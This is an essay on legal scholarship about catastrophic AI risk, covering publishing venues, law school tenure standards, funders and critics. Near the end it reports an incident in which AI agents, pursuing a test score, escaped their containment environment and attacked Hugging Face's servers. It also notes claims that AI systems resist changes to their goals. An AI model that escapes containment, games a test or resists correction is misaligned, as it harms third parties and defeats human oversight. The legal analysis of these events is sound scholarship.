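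Parts of the article became dated even in those few months. Its evidence of models' legal knowledge includes GPT-4's scores on a benchmark where newer models soon did better. The article also relies on the February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models. The argument that an AI agent could have legal duties without having rights doesn't depend on either, and it becomes more relevant as agents improve.

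*AI Rights for Human Safety* took much longer. Salib and Goldstein posted a draft on August 1, 2024. Virginia had accepted the article by June 2025 and printed it in June 2026, about 22 months after the draft. The authors updated it in the meantime, and the printed introduction mentions Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. An example is easy to change at that stage, but the argument is harder to change because students have already edited it and checked its sources.

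The law can also change before an article is published. Kolt's April 2024 article criticised the proposed version of the EU's AI Act, and the final Act came into force four months later. The article opens with the launch of ChatGPT, which had happened more than a year earlier. His five principles for regulators have stayed more relevant because they don't depend on a particular model or draft law.

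An author can plan for new model releases by stating the conditions under which the argument applies. Salib and Goldstein's argument covers any AI system that is at least somewhat misaligned, can think strategically, and is at least moderately capable of getting things done in the real world. A new model may or may not meet those conditions, but its release doesn't make the reasoning obsolete. Examples that will age can go in the introduction and footnotes, where they are easiest to replace.

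### Other places to publish

A law review article is often the wrong choice for a scholar who needs to reach people quickly or needs to reach engineers. The table compares the main alternatives. The last column is a rough judgment, since law schools set their own standards.

| Venue | Speed | Main readers | Likely weight in an American law school |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law review | Offer often within weeks; print months or years later | Law professors, some judges and officials | High |
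| Peer-reviewed law and technology journal | Usually slow, one journal at a time | Specialists | Moderate to high, depending on the school |
| arXiv and computer science conferences | Almost immediate on arXiv; fixed dates for conferences | AI researchers | Low to moderate |
| Lawfare essay | Days or weeks | Lawyers, officials and other scholars | Low as scholarship, useful as evidence of influence |
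| Think-tank report | Weeks or months | Officials and legislative staff | Low to moderate |

Peer-reviewed journals offer the expert scrutiny that student editors can't. Salib's main complaint about them is that authors write for the few people likely to review their work, so they choose narrow questions and familiar methods. These journals still make sense for someone who may apply for jobs in Britain or elsewhere in Europe. Many American law and technology journals are student-edited, so anyone who wants peer review should check before submitting.

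Computer scientists post papers on arXiv, a public site, and cite them before any reviewer has approved them. Conferences then decide by a fixed date whether to accept them. Graduate students do much of the reviewing, and more senior researchers make the final decisions. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, said that conference papers are limited to about eight to 12 pages, whereas Salib and Goldstein's draft ran to 88. This route suits work on legal alignment particularly well, because the engineers who train the models are the ones who would have to use the ideas. But a torts professor may not know whether a given conference is any good.

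Lawfare is much better than a law review for an urgent argument. In 2024, Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argued there that tort law should play an important but secondary role in governing frontier AI. By August, Weil had published a reply on the same site. The exchange could happen in one summer because neither side had to wait for a law review. Short pieces can also become sources for long ones. Salib wrote a Lawfare essay in January 2025 on signs that AI systems might escape human control, and his Virginia article later cites it as evidence that existing systems resist attempts to change their goals.

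Think tanks can publish at several lengths. The Institute for Law & AI lists 12 pieces dated between August 2024 and January 2025. Five are research articles, and the others are reports, commentaries and a blog post. Charlie Bullock wrote the blog post in October 2024 about an AI regulation the Commerce Department had just proposed. An agency can still change a proposed rule, so a post that month could be more useful to officials than a better article a year later.

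The audience for law reviews is smaller than their prestige suggests. Salib told AXRP that, to a first approximation, nobody reads the articles, "not even law professors". He said people use them more like reference books, reading the introduction and then looking up the answer to whatever objection they have in mind.

A few articles do change policy. Salib's example is Lina Khan, who as a student wrote a piece for the *Yale Law Journal* arguing that a company's size can itself be a problem. Her argument became popular among progressives, and President Biden later made her chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Her case is exceptional, but a short essay probably couldn't have set out the argument in enough detail for an agency to use.

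Scholars can publish in more than one format. Weil spent about six months researching and writing his article on tort law, according to his online forum summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. In 2024, about three years before the article was due in print, he also defended the idea on a podcast and in Lawfare, and co-wrote a policy report on insuring AI risks.

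## Earning tenure and keeping independence from funders

Weil's podcast interview and policy report reached people who don't read law reviews, but law schools base tenure decisions mainly on articles. The published tenure standards suit this field better than a newcomer might fear. The main difficulties are who writes the outside letters and how much credit a professor gets for work done with engineers. Grants can help a professor finish the articles, but they also give colleagues a reason to wonder whether the donors influenced the conclusions.

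### What law schools ask for

The table shows what three schools ask of an assistant professor, based on UNC School of Law's *Faculty Hiring, Promotion, Reappointment, & Tenure Procedures*, Lewis & Clark Law School's *Promotion and Tenure Reviews* and FSU College of Law's *Faculty Bylaws* (2024).

| | North Carolina | Lewis & Clark | Florida State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | Three, mostly written since taking the post | Two, published or accepted | Normally three, for tenure as an associate professor |
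| Outside reviewers | At least four | At least three for new hires | Some, but no set number |
| Timing | Review in the sixth year | Review in the fifth or sixth year | Tenure normally after five years |
| Co-authored work | Encouraged; the committee judges the candidate's share | Counts; the school asks co-authors how much the candidate did | Counts, but may be worth less |

Schools differ in how firmly they state these numbers. UNC treats three articles as a minimum that nearly all successful candidates will have met. UALR's *Publication Requirements for Promotion and Tenure* sets a minimum of two, and the University of Houston Law Center, where Salib teaches, doesn't prescribe a uniform list of accomplishments.

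Committees also assess teaching and service. At UNC School of Law, two tenured professors normally sit in on at least two hours of each of two courses, and the committee reads all the candidate's student evaluations. For service, UNC asks only for a "developing commitment." Neglecting a torts class to write about AI is therefore riskier than turning down committee work.

UNC's full professors then vote by secret ballot. The dean normally treats opposition from a third or more of the voters as a no, and opposition from a fifth or less as a yes. If 24 professors vote, eight votes against a candidate will usually block her, four or fewer usually won't, and the dean decides if there are five to seven. A candidate can therefore get tenure even if a few colleagues, but not many, think her subject is science fiction.

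Chilton, Masur and Rozema (2020) report in *Rethinking Law School Tenure Standards* that 95 percent of tenure-track hires in law schools receive tenure. Law schools would have to raise their denial rate by 30 percentage points to match the hard sciences, according to the abstract reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is It Too Easy to Get Tenure at Law Schools?*. The study's data cover professors who earned tenure at leading schools between 1970 and 2007, so standards may have changed since. Nobody seems to have published a rate for scholars of catastrophic AI risk, who are so few that one or two denials would change it a lot.

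In the blog post *Rethinking Law School Tenure Standards*, which shares its title with the article, Chilton argues that law teaching is so hard to break into in large part because schools rarely deny tenure. Few posts open up when professors almost never leave. For someone considering this career, getting hired is probably a much bigger obstacle than getting tenure.

### How the rules would treat one file

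Suppose Ana, the hypothetical candidate, starts teaching in July 2029 and comes up for tenure five years later. The table shows what she has written by then and how each school would probably treat it.

| Ana's work | North Carolina | Lewis & Clark | Florida State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-talk paper, finished before she started, accepted in September 2029 | Doesn't count | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
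| Torts article, sole author | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Article on insurance for AI developers, sole author | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Computer science conference paper with three engineers | May count | Unclear | The committee sets its value |
| Two think-tank reports and testimony to a state legislature | Mainly service | Supplement only | Reports may count for a little; testimony is probably service |

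Ana has three articles that count toward tenure at Lewis & Clark, which requires two. At the other schools, which require three, only two of her articles count, so her case there may depend on the conference paper.

The most surprising difference concerns the job-talk paper. UNC counts only work that a professor did mostly after taking the post, so a paper she only tidied up before publication is excluded, though one she substantially rewrote could qualify. Lewis & Clark Law School goes by the date of acceptance and treats anything a journal accepted before she arrived as a supplement. Ana's paper wouldn't have counted there either if she had taken a journal's offer in the spring of 2029. The articles that fellows write before they are hired may therefore help them get the job but do little for their tenure cases.

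The conference paper is risky because the standards are written for journal articles. UNC School of Law accepts that a short article in a peer-reviewed journal can equal a long law review article if the research was demanding. Its committee could easily extend that reasoning to an eight-page conference paper, but it doesn't have to. FSU College of Law judges a piece partly by its length, the quality of the journal and co-authorship, and this paper could lose credit on all three.

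Joint work also involves more paperwork. Lewis & Clark asks co-authors to estimate the nature and proportion of the candidate's contribution. For *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, which has 17 authors, that could mean 16 letters. A law professor who wrote one clearly marked section of such a paper would find it easier to show their contribution than one who commented on every draft.

Policy writing helps a tenure case less than its influence might suggest. At Lewis & Clark, institutional white papers, legal briefs and testimony can supplement articles but not replace them. UNC usually counts only unpaid work as service, so paid consulting for a think tank might not count even as service. But UNC also values "engagement", or work with people outside the university for the public good, and lets engaged scholarship count as both scholarship and service. FSU considers an article's demonstrable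 effect on the legal profession. If Ana's insurance article persuaded a state to change its law, it might earn more credit, but a report with the same effect would probably earn less than the article.

### Who can write the letters

UNC wants outside reviewers who are established experts with no close personal connection to the candidate, and it rules out friends, mentors and co-authors. The field is small, so this excludes a large share of the people who know the candidate's work best.

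By the earlier count, the field has at least twelve professors and three fellows. Eight of those fifteen wrote the Lawfare research agenda together, so if one of the eight came up for tenure, UNC's rule would bar the other seven from reviewing. At least two of the remaining seven people are fellows, who probably wouldn't qualify as established experts. That leaves at most five of the fifteen to write at least four letters, and some of them may be the candidate's friends.

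LawAI's fellowship adds to the problem by pairing each fellow with an academic mentor from its network. The mentor can help the fellow get hired but couldn't review her work for tenure at UNC. Meeting people at workshops is safer, because UNC accepts reviewers who know a candidate from scholarly panels.

Most of the letters will therefore come from scholars of technology law, torts, administrative law or whatever field the article belongs to. UNC has found that many areas of legal scholarship are small, and it stopped having the candidate and the committee draw up separate lists of reviewers because the same names kept appearing on both. It also lets candidates name people who are unlikely to review them fairly, such as someone whose work they have strongly criticised or who disagrees with their policy preferences. Ana should use this option sparingly, because if she objects to everyone who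 doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe, the committee may conclude that only people who share her view like her work.

As with references for a first job, a sceptical torts scholar can write a useful letter about how well Ana handles the cases, but not about an article whose only contribution is an estimate of the danger. UNC allows reviewers from other disciplines, so the committee could ask an AI researcher to assess the conference paper.

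### A long probation in a fast-moving subject

In LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the director writes that rapid progress in AI has shortened the time available for careful intervention. At UNC, Ana would not submit her tenure file until September 2034, and if her colleagues turned her down, she would leave in 2036. On average, the forecasters Bliss cites expected artificial general intelligence in 2031. If they are roughly right, Ana will be untenured during the years when her work could matter most.

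She can't do much to speed up the process. UNC regards a review in under four years as rare, and a candidate whose early review is unsuccessful still loses her job when her contract ends. However, she can publish and advise legislators before she has tenure, as Weil did. Touro has since promoted him to associate professor, according to LawAI's *Prof Gabriel Weil*, though that title doesn't always come with tenure.

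Someone who is confident that AI will transform society within five years should probably consider a government or think-tank job instead of an academic one. Tenure is worth more to someone unsure about the timing, because it lets her keep working on the subject for decades even if funding and public interest disappear.

The subject also has advantages for tenure. Weil says in Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil* that he found non-lawyers discussing how liability might reduce AI risk without engaging with existing tort doctrine. Once he understood the risk, he could contribute quickly. An assistant professor in a crowded field may need years to find a gap that large. Lewis & Clark expressly accepts scholarship that describes emerging legal or social challenges and how the law might address them, which fits most of this work.

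Attention from outside the university may also help a scholar's reputation. FSU wants a candidate for associate professor to be gaining national or international recognition as a scholar. Vox called Weil's paper "fascinating", though it also warned that the people who fear extinction from AI could be wildly wrong, and Touro publicised the coverage. A committee shouldn't treat a news story as peer review, but the story may lead other scholars to read the paper, and some of them could later review it.

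### Where the grants come from

The best-documented grants to law professors in this field come from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. These grants vary widely in size.

Open Philanthropy's *Touro College & University System — AI Governance Legal Research* records $19,783 for Weil's research. According to Touro, the money went toward a research assistant, extra travel and other research expenses. Good Ventures' *Hebrew University of Jerusalem — Governance of AI Lab* records $2,725,000, almost 140 times as much, for Kolt's lab to study AI governance and legal alignment.

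Two other grants went to American law professors who don't appear among the field's main authors. Longterm Wiki's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, which reproduces the funder's description, lists a grant of $1,536,222 for Edward Parson and Richard Re to hire two fellows for three years, publish papers and hold meetings. Longterm Wiki's *University of Pennsylvania — AI Governance Roundtables* lists a grant of $110,000 over two years, awarded in September 2023, for Peter Conti-Brown to run discussions on what AI governance could learn from financial regulation.

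Smaller payments reach more people. LawAI's *Workshop on Law-Following AI* offered each presenter $1,000. LawAI credits a British government research agency and a Cambridge research centre with supporting the 2025 workshop, so some of the support was public money.

A funder's influence depends more on how much the recipient relies on the grant than on the grant's size. Weil already had a salary from Touro, so without his grant he would have lost an assistant and some trips. The director of a lab that depends on one funder may have to lay people off if the funder doesn't renew. A fellow whose whole salary comes from donors is even more vulnerable, because she also needs a permanent job within two or three years. All four research grants came from the same funder's programme on risks from advanced AI, so a scholar who fell out with that funder would have few obvious alternatives for this kind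 of funding.

Salib's unsuccessful request for symposium money illustrates a different risk. Under the proposal, if no leading law review agreed to a symposium, his group could spend the money on something else, such as a prize competition, as long as it aimed to reduce existential risk by making AI safety more prominent in law. That is a normal promise to a donor, but a prize awarded on those terms would be hard to defend to a colleague who thinks scholars should first ask whether the risk is real.

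### What LawAI promises its fellows

LawAI has written unusually detailed terms to protect its academic fellows. It promises not to let external funders choose fellows or direct or veto their research. Fellows pick their own questions, methods and conclusions, and submit articles to journals without asking LawAI's permission. They may criticise LawAI and its funders. LawAI also does paid consulting for governments, nonprofits and companies, but fellows don't have to take part and can ask never to be approached about it. Under their contracts, fellows keep the rights to their scholarship and teaching materials, as long as these contain no confidential information.

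These terms would stop a donor from suppressing an article. They have less effect on who gets to write one, because LawAI selects fellows partly for how well their research interests fit its expectation of changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 good applicants expect changes that large and 60 don't. If LawAI picks two fellows from the 40, both can write whatever they like, but they will probably write as if such changes are coming. A hiring committee that later sees a growing literature on transformative AI could mistake the effect of selection for a change of opinion among legal scholars.

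LawAI is open about this and welcomes a fairly wide range of approaches, including conservative legal thought, critical legal studies, and law and economics. Fellows don't have to follow its research agenda. A sceptic could propose a project on whether the expected changes will happen, though it's hard to know how LawAI would rate that proposal against one based on the assumption that they will.

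The terms have two smaller gaps. The first is that the rule against donors influencing who gets a fellowship covers only external funders, and LawAI discloses that some employees who may influence hiring have donated to it. The second is that a fellow who hopes for a third year has some reason to please the people who will judge whether her work is strong enough, whatever freedom the terms give her.

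### The law and economics precedent

Law and economics is the closest precedent for donors building up a school of legal thought. The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative funder, made its first grant in the area in 1974, giving $100,000 to a centre that Henry Manne ran at the University of Miami, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. From 1977 to 2002 it spent more than $68 million on the movement, according to the Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*. The Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus* divides a similar total into about $50 million for work within law schools and $20 million for individual research and special programmes. The Roundtable is an association of donors and admires what Olin did, so its figures are more useful than its opinion of Olin's work.

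Olin spent an average of about $2.6 million a year, which after inflation is probably more than the $5.1 million LawAI spent in 2025. Much of Olin's money paid for research centres at universities such as Harvard, Yale and Stanford, while LawAI's pays mainly for a think tank. A university centre can outlast its founding donor and shapes which colleagues a young scholar meets every day, so Olin's approach probably did more to make its subject respectable in law schools.

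The funders had political aims. Steven Teles, a historian of the movement, wrote that conservative foundations saw law and economics as a critique of state intervention and a way to gain "a foothold in the world of elite law schools" (quoted in U.S. Intellectual History Blog, 2014). He also noted that many of the field's most prestigious practitioners were quite liberal.

Over time the scholars moved away from what their funders wanted. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's summary of Teles's account, moderate liberals came to dominate law and economics as it became mainstream, and the work became more mathematical. Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008) reported that the foundation spent the last of its money and closed in 2005, leaving the movement without a major source of funds. By then many of the movement's scholars had permanent posts and could keep writing without grants. This is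 mildly reassuring, since it suggests that donors lose control of a field once universities employ its scholars. Scholars of catastrophic AI risk haven't reached that point, at least in the think tanks.

The movement also trained judges. Manne's Law and Economics Center ran a two-week economics course for federal judges from 1976 to 1998, with substantial funding from pro-business foundations and corporations. The Center paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

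*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) tested whether the course changed how judges ruled. The researchers compared each judge's decisions before and after attending, using colleagues on the same court in the same year as a baseline. Courts assign cases almost at random, so attendees should have received cases similar to their colleagues'. The course was usually full and took applicants in order, which made it harder for judges to attend just as their views were changing. The data covered published appeals court opinions and a million criminal sentencing decisions.

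After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They ruled against regulatory agencies more often, particularly in labour and environmental cases, and were more likely to send defendants to prison. Ash and colleagues can't completely rule out that judges chose when to attend because their outlook had changed. Some judges also went on to advanced courses, which may account for part of the effect. But neither a judge's party nor the wording of the law would explain a change that followed attendance, so the study is good evidence that the teaching mattered.

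The teachers included liberal economists as well as conservatives, and judges appointed by both parties enjoyed the course. One regular instructor, George Priest, said the organisers kept the liberals to topics where their politics hardly mattered, such as supply and demand. If he is right, the organisers could influence the lessons by choosing each lecturer's topics, without telling any lecturer what to say. The choice of fellows could influence AI scholarship in much the same way.

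The study also suggests that teaching judges directly can work for scholars who want courts to adopt new liability rules, though it would probably be harder for AI risk. Ash and colleagues think economics persuaded judges because it was a rigorous social science, and Manne's instructors could assign standard textbooks. Specialists still disagree enormously about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a course that taught one estimate would deserve more suspicion than a course on supply and demand.

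### Keeping one foot in an established field

Ana's safest plan is to write at least three articles before tenure that a torts scholar with no interest in AI could judge. They could all still be about AI, provided that each also answers a question about negligence, damages or insurance. Someone in administrative law could do the same with articles on how agencies update technical thresholds or justify emergency rules. Ana's conference paper with engineers can then add to her tenure case without deciding it.

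She should also consider the letters when choosing co-authors. By her second year she could list eight or so established scholars who might review her work, send them drafts, and avoid writing with them until she has tenure. When she does write with others, a short note of who did what, agreed at the time, will be more reliable than their memories several years later.

Before starting a technical paper, Ana should ask her dean and the tenure committee in writing how they would count it. A friendly remark in an annual meeting isn't enough, since UNC School of Law warns professors not to treat the dean's comments there as a sign of whether they will get tenure. She can limit policy work to projects based on an article, such as testimony on the rule it proposes, and leave long reports until later.

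A grant like Weil's suits an untenured professor because it pays for research help while the university pays her salary. She should disclose it in the first footnote of any article it supported, and ask the funder to agree in advance that it won't see or approve drafts. LawAI's terms for its fellows are a good model for that agreement. If her research then persuades her that the danger is smaller than she thought, she can say so in print and still have her teaching job.

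## How technology law scholars have received the work

Ana's future colleagues will include technology law scholars, who work on privacy, platforms, intellectual property, robotics and algorithms. Most came to AI without thinking about catastrophe. Few seem to have written a full response to the articles on catastrophic AI risk. They have more often criticised the public campaign about extinction, or a particular bill. Much of that criticism dates from 2023 and 2024, when AI systems could do far less than they can now.

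### Extinction and present harms

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including executives of companies that build AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, responded in Undark magazine that year. He considered some of the signers friends and thought most were sincere, but he expected the campaign to do harm.

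Calo first argues that warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company very little. Dealing with the errors, discrimination, surveillance and job losses that AI already causes takes staff and money, and investors had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off people who worked on privacy, security and ethics. He predicted that efforts to prevent extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science labs.

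Calo's second argument is that warnings of doom help sell AI. A company that calls its product powerful enough to end humanity is also telling customers not to get left behind. Policymakers who believe the company may regulate less because they don't want China to get there first. Calo accepted in theory the reply that people can worry about both kinds of harm, but he wrote that money and attention are finite in practice.

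Much of this depends on his view that the danger was small. He saw no obvious path from the models of 2023 to a system that could form hostile intent or get around every attempt to contain it. If the danger is large, it's worth working on even if some companies benefit from the publicity. His point about motives also applies much less to law professors than to the executives, because the professors have no AI product to sell.

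*The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, by Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), is the most direct reply from inside the field. They agree with Calo about executives who talk only of long-term danger while fighting regulation today, but they think the same rules often address both present and long-term harms. Their example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Testers can learn whether the model produces abusive text, how easily someone could manipulate it, and what dangerous information it contains.

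They also argue that some legislators who care little about privacy or discrimination might vote for a broad AI law because they fear a catastrophe. Once the law exists, amending it to deal with new dangers is easier than passing a new one.

This argument is convincing for rules about how developers test their models, but less so for other rules. For example, a right to appeal an automated rejection helps a job applicant but does nothing about biological weapons, while protecting a model from theft does little for the applicant. Calo's point about finite resources also still applies to enforcement, because an agency with 50 investigators has to decide how many to assign to each problem.

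### Is attention really diverted?

The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, some about its immediate harms, and some about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

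Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

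| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Estimated change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| 2 | Significance, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Significance, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

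Only one of the seven results suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses the usual standard. It also disappeared in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every harm instead of one. Every group in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, at least for the few minutes between reading and answering. They are much weaker evidence against Calo's argument. Participants could rate every harm highly, but a legislative committee with time for one AI bill has to choose. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes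 that the experiments count against a simple theory of distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests the logic of the distraction argument. In one version, talk of extinction increased hype and investment, which drew attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development made more people worry about extinction. The paper still accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

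The actions of governments and donors in 2023 provide mixed evidence. President Biden's October executive order covered discrimination, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Days later, at Britain's AI Safety Summit, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million, more than twice its previous grant to the group. Nobody can know what any of them would have done without the extinction statement.

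Nobody seems to have measured the effect on law schools either. Donors who pay for research on catastrophic AI risk probably wouldn't have paid for privacy research instead. But a school with one technology law post can fill it with only one person, and a privacy scholar on the hiring committee may reasonably see a candidate like Ana as competition.

The two subjects have become harder to separate. In a 2026 paper that sorts AI harms for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein list security threats alongside biased decisions, surveillance, misinformation, economic inequality and psychological harm. Rozenshtein was one of the eight scholars behind the 2024 research agenda on AI safety.

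### What critics said after the Hugging Face attack

Calo's 2023 essay may not reflect his current view. In the summer of 2026, he discussed OpenAI's responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face with the news agency AFP, whose report The Straits Times published as *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. He doubted that a criminal case would succeed, since the company would have to have been at least reckless. He thought civil cases would get easier because, although OpenAI could point out that nothing like this had happened before, proving that a later incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

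Those comments are about liability for a cyberattack, and Calo didn't revisit what he had written about extinction. One part of his 2023 argument looks weaker now, because AI agents have escaped an environment meant to contain them. But they were trying to do well on a test, which is very different from the hostile intent he had in mind, and OpenAI later contained them.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) raise a different form of his suspicion that alarming language suits the companies. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, they object to AI companies calling the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating the attack. If the investigators concentrate on how the models behaved and neglect the managers' decisions and the environment the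 company designed, they may end up helping the company defend itself.

Gabriel Weil's comments on the same attack show how the label could matter in court. By July 2026 he had moved to the University of Houston, where Salib teaches. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, he compares an AI agent to a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer is too rough with a customer at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. If courts treated AI agents like employees, OpenAI would probably be liable, because its agents were pursuing the test score it had asked for. A company whose model had acquired a goal of its own would probably not be liable.

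Under that rule, every defendant would want to call its agents rogue. Weil prefers strict liability, like that of people who keep wild animals, which largely avoids the problem because the company would pay whether or not its agents were rogue. Weil, who worries about catastrophe, could support the same statute as Nguyen and colleagues, who worry about corporate excuses.

### What risk regulation leaves out

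Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, criticised the tools lawmakers were choosing. In April 2023, *The Developing Law of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) examined guidance from Singapore, a voluntary framework from the US standards agency and the EU's draft AI Act. All three were forms of risk regulation, which tries to measure and reduce a technology's harm across society while keeping its benefits. Companies usually had to assess a system's risks themselves before releasing it.

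Her main criticism is that regulators concentrate on harms they can measure. An agency can count how often a facial recognition system misidentifies people and require the company to improve it. But a perfectly accurate system would still let a government follow everyone in public, and error rates don't measure that harm. The draft EU Act had the same priorities. It required independent approval for some products with safety risks, but usually let companies certify their own products when the risk was mainly to people's fundamental rights.

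Risk regulation also typically gives an injured person no compensation and no hearing at which to challenge a decision. It rests on the assumption that regulators can fix a technology, so they may never ask whether anyone should use it.

Some of this applies to laws on catastrophic AI risk, such as California's SB 53, which defines that risk by deaths, serious injuries and property damage. An AI system that let police identify everyone at a protest could do great harm to political freedom without coming close to the law's threshold. Scholars in the field can answer that a law about catastrophes needs a threshold and that other laws should protect rights. That is reasonable if legislators pass those other laws.

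On other points, Kaminski's views are close to the field's. She warned that regulators tend to treat what they don't know as zero. In her example, nuclear regulators assumed that solid waste buried in rock would stay there, but cracks in the rock let water through, and plutonium can travel in water. Kolt makes much the same point about AI and rare disasters. Kaminski also complained that AI risk regulation largely ignored licensing and lawsuits, which Arbel and colleagues, as well as Weil, have since proposed using.

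Kaminski liked lawsuits partly because they force companies to disclose what they knew. Weil's punitive damages would do this too, but they would also require a jury to put a number on the risk of extinction. Kaminski warned that apparently scientific numbers can hide value judgments, and Weil's formula seems vulnerable to that. She was writing before almost all of the field's main articles appeared, so she was criticizing the tools, not these scholars.

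### Lemley and Lessig on SB 1047

Mark Lemley of Stanford questioned whether California's SB 1047 was worth having. In *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, a Stanford Law School interview from shortly before the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, he called the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated" and said people were confusing the ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. He accepted that some AI projects, such as autonomous weapons, were dangerous, but thought the bill's safeguards were overkill for a system designed to write poetry.

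He also said that Google could easily afford to set up a compliance system, but a start-up might struggle. A company that releases its code publicly can't track how others change the code, so it can't be sure that an off switch will keep working. He wanted national or global rules, although he admitted that Congress was unlikely to pass any.

His argument about public code is his strongest, because it doesn't depend on how likely rogue AI is. A duty that a developer can't perform may amount to a ban on releasing the model. Some supporters of regulation might accept a ban, given how cheaply MIT researchers removed the safeguards from one of Meta's models, but they would then have to defend it openly, which is harder than defending an off switch.

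The argument about start-ups is weaker. Lessig, a Harvard law professor and one of the founders of internet law, supported the bill in an article for The Nation (2024). He explained that it initially covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, or $10 million to fine-tune. A small company with a poetry program would have spent far less. He described the bill as doing "one small but incredibly important thing", making developers of the most advanced models adopt and follow safety protocols. He blamed the industry's money for the opposition.

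Two of the best-known people in technology law disagreed about the same bill, so it would be wrong to call technology law as a whole hostile to scholarship on catastrophic AI risk. Lemley's comments on intelligence also judged the models of 2024. They matter less for systems that can break into another company's servers, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the system is really intelligent.

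### General law and the law of the horse

Lessig had defended specialised study of technology long before. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on cyberspace that cyberspace law made no more sense as a subject than "the law of the horse". Courts decide many cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them. He argued that a course collecting these cases would teach students little, because the general rules of contract and tort already cover disputes such as sales and kicks. Students would do better to learn those rules and apply them to horses.

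Lessig replied in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1999 that lawyers could learn from cyberspace the general lesson that software design controls behaviour much as a law does. O'Keefe and colleagues borrowed this idea for law-following AI.

Easterbrook's "law of the horse" objection is still a good test for an article on catastrophic AI risk. If contract or tort law would handle a problem well, the problem doesn't need its own law of AI. Weil's work passes more easily than most because tort law in general deals poorly with harm too large for anyone to pay for.

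In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska argues that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, and then pass laws against it. The Catholic Church, for example, first praised the printing press as a "divine art" and later worried that it would undermine the Church's authority. Dickinson thinks that legislators know too little about fast-moving technologies to write good rules for them, and that agencies take too long to correct bad ones. The rules can also protect large companies. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, Bluesky, a small competitor, stopped operating there.

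Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, explain what courts could do instead. Defamation liability depends on whether someone culpably published a false and damaging statement. It has never required that a human write the words, so it can cover a chatbot. For physical accidents, courts can ask whether a product had a design defect or whether its operator was careless. When a system is too complex for a victim to show what went wrong, courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself.

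Dickinson and Frazier also think bad statutes last and spread. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard, and manufacturers everywhere used flame retardants that turned out to be potentially toxic. They admit that courts can be slow, but say slowness may be better than locking in a mistake.

That answer works for most technologies but is least convincing for catastrophes. A court can't undo a million deaths, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad statute, even if it takes years. Dickinson and Frazier would allow narrow, temporary statutes if truly new and systemic risks emerge, so their disagreement with the rest of the field is partly about whether such risks have emerged yet.

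The Hugging Face attack is the first serious test of their view. Weil thinks OpenAI may not be liable under existing law, because negligence would be hard to prove. But his solution, strict liability, also comes from the common law. He and Dickinson may differ mainly on whether judges will extend it on their own.

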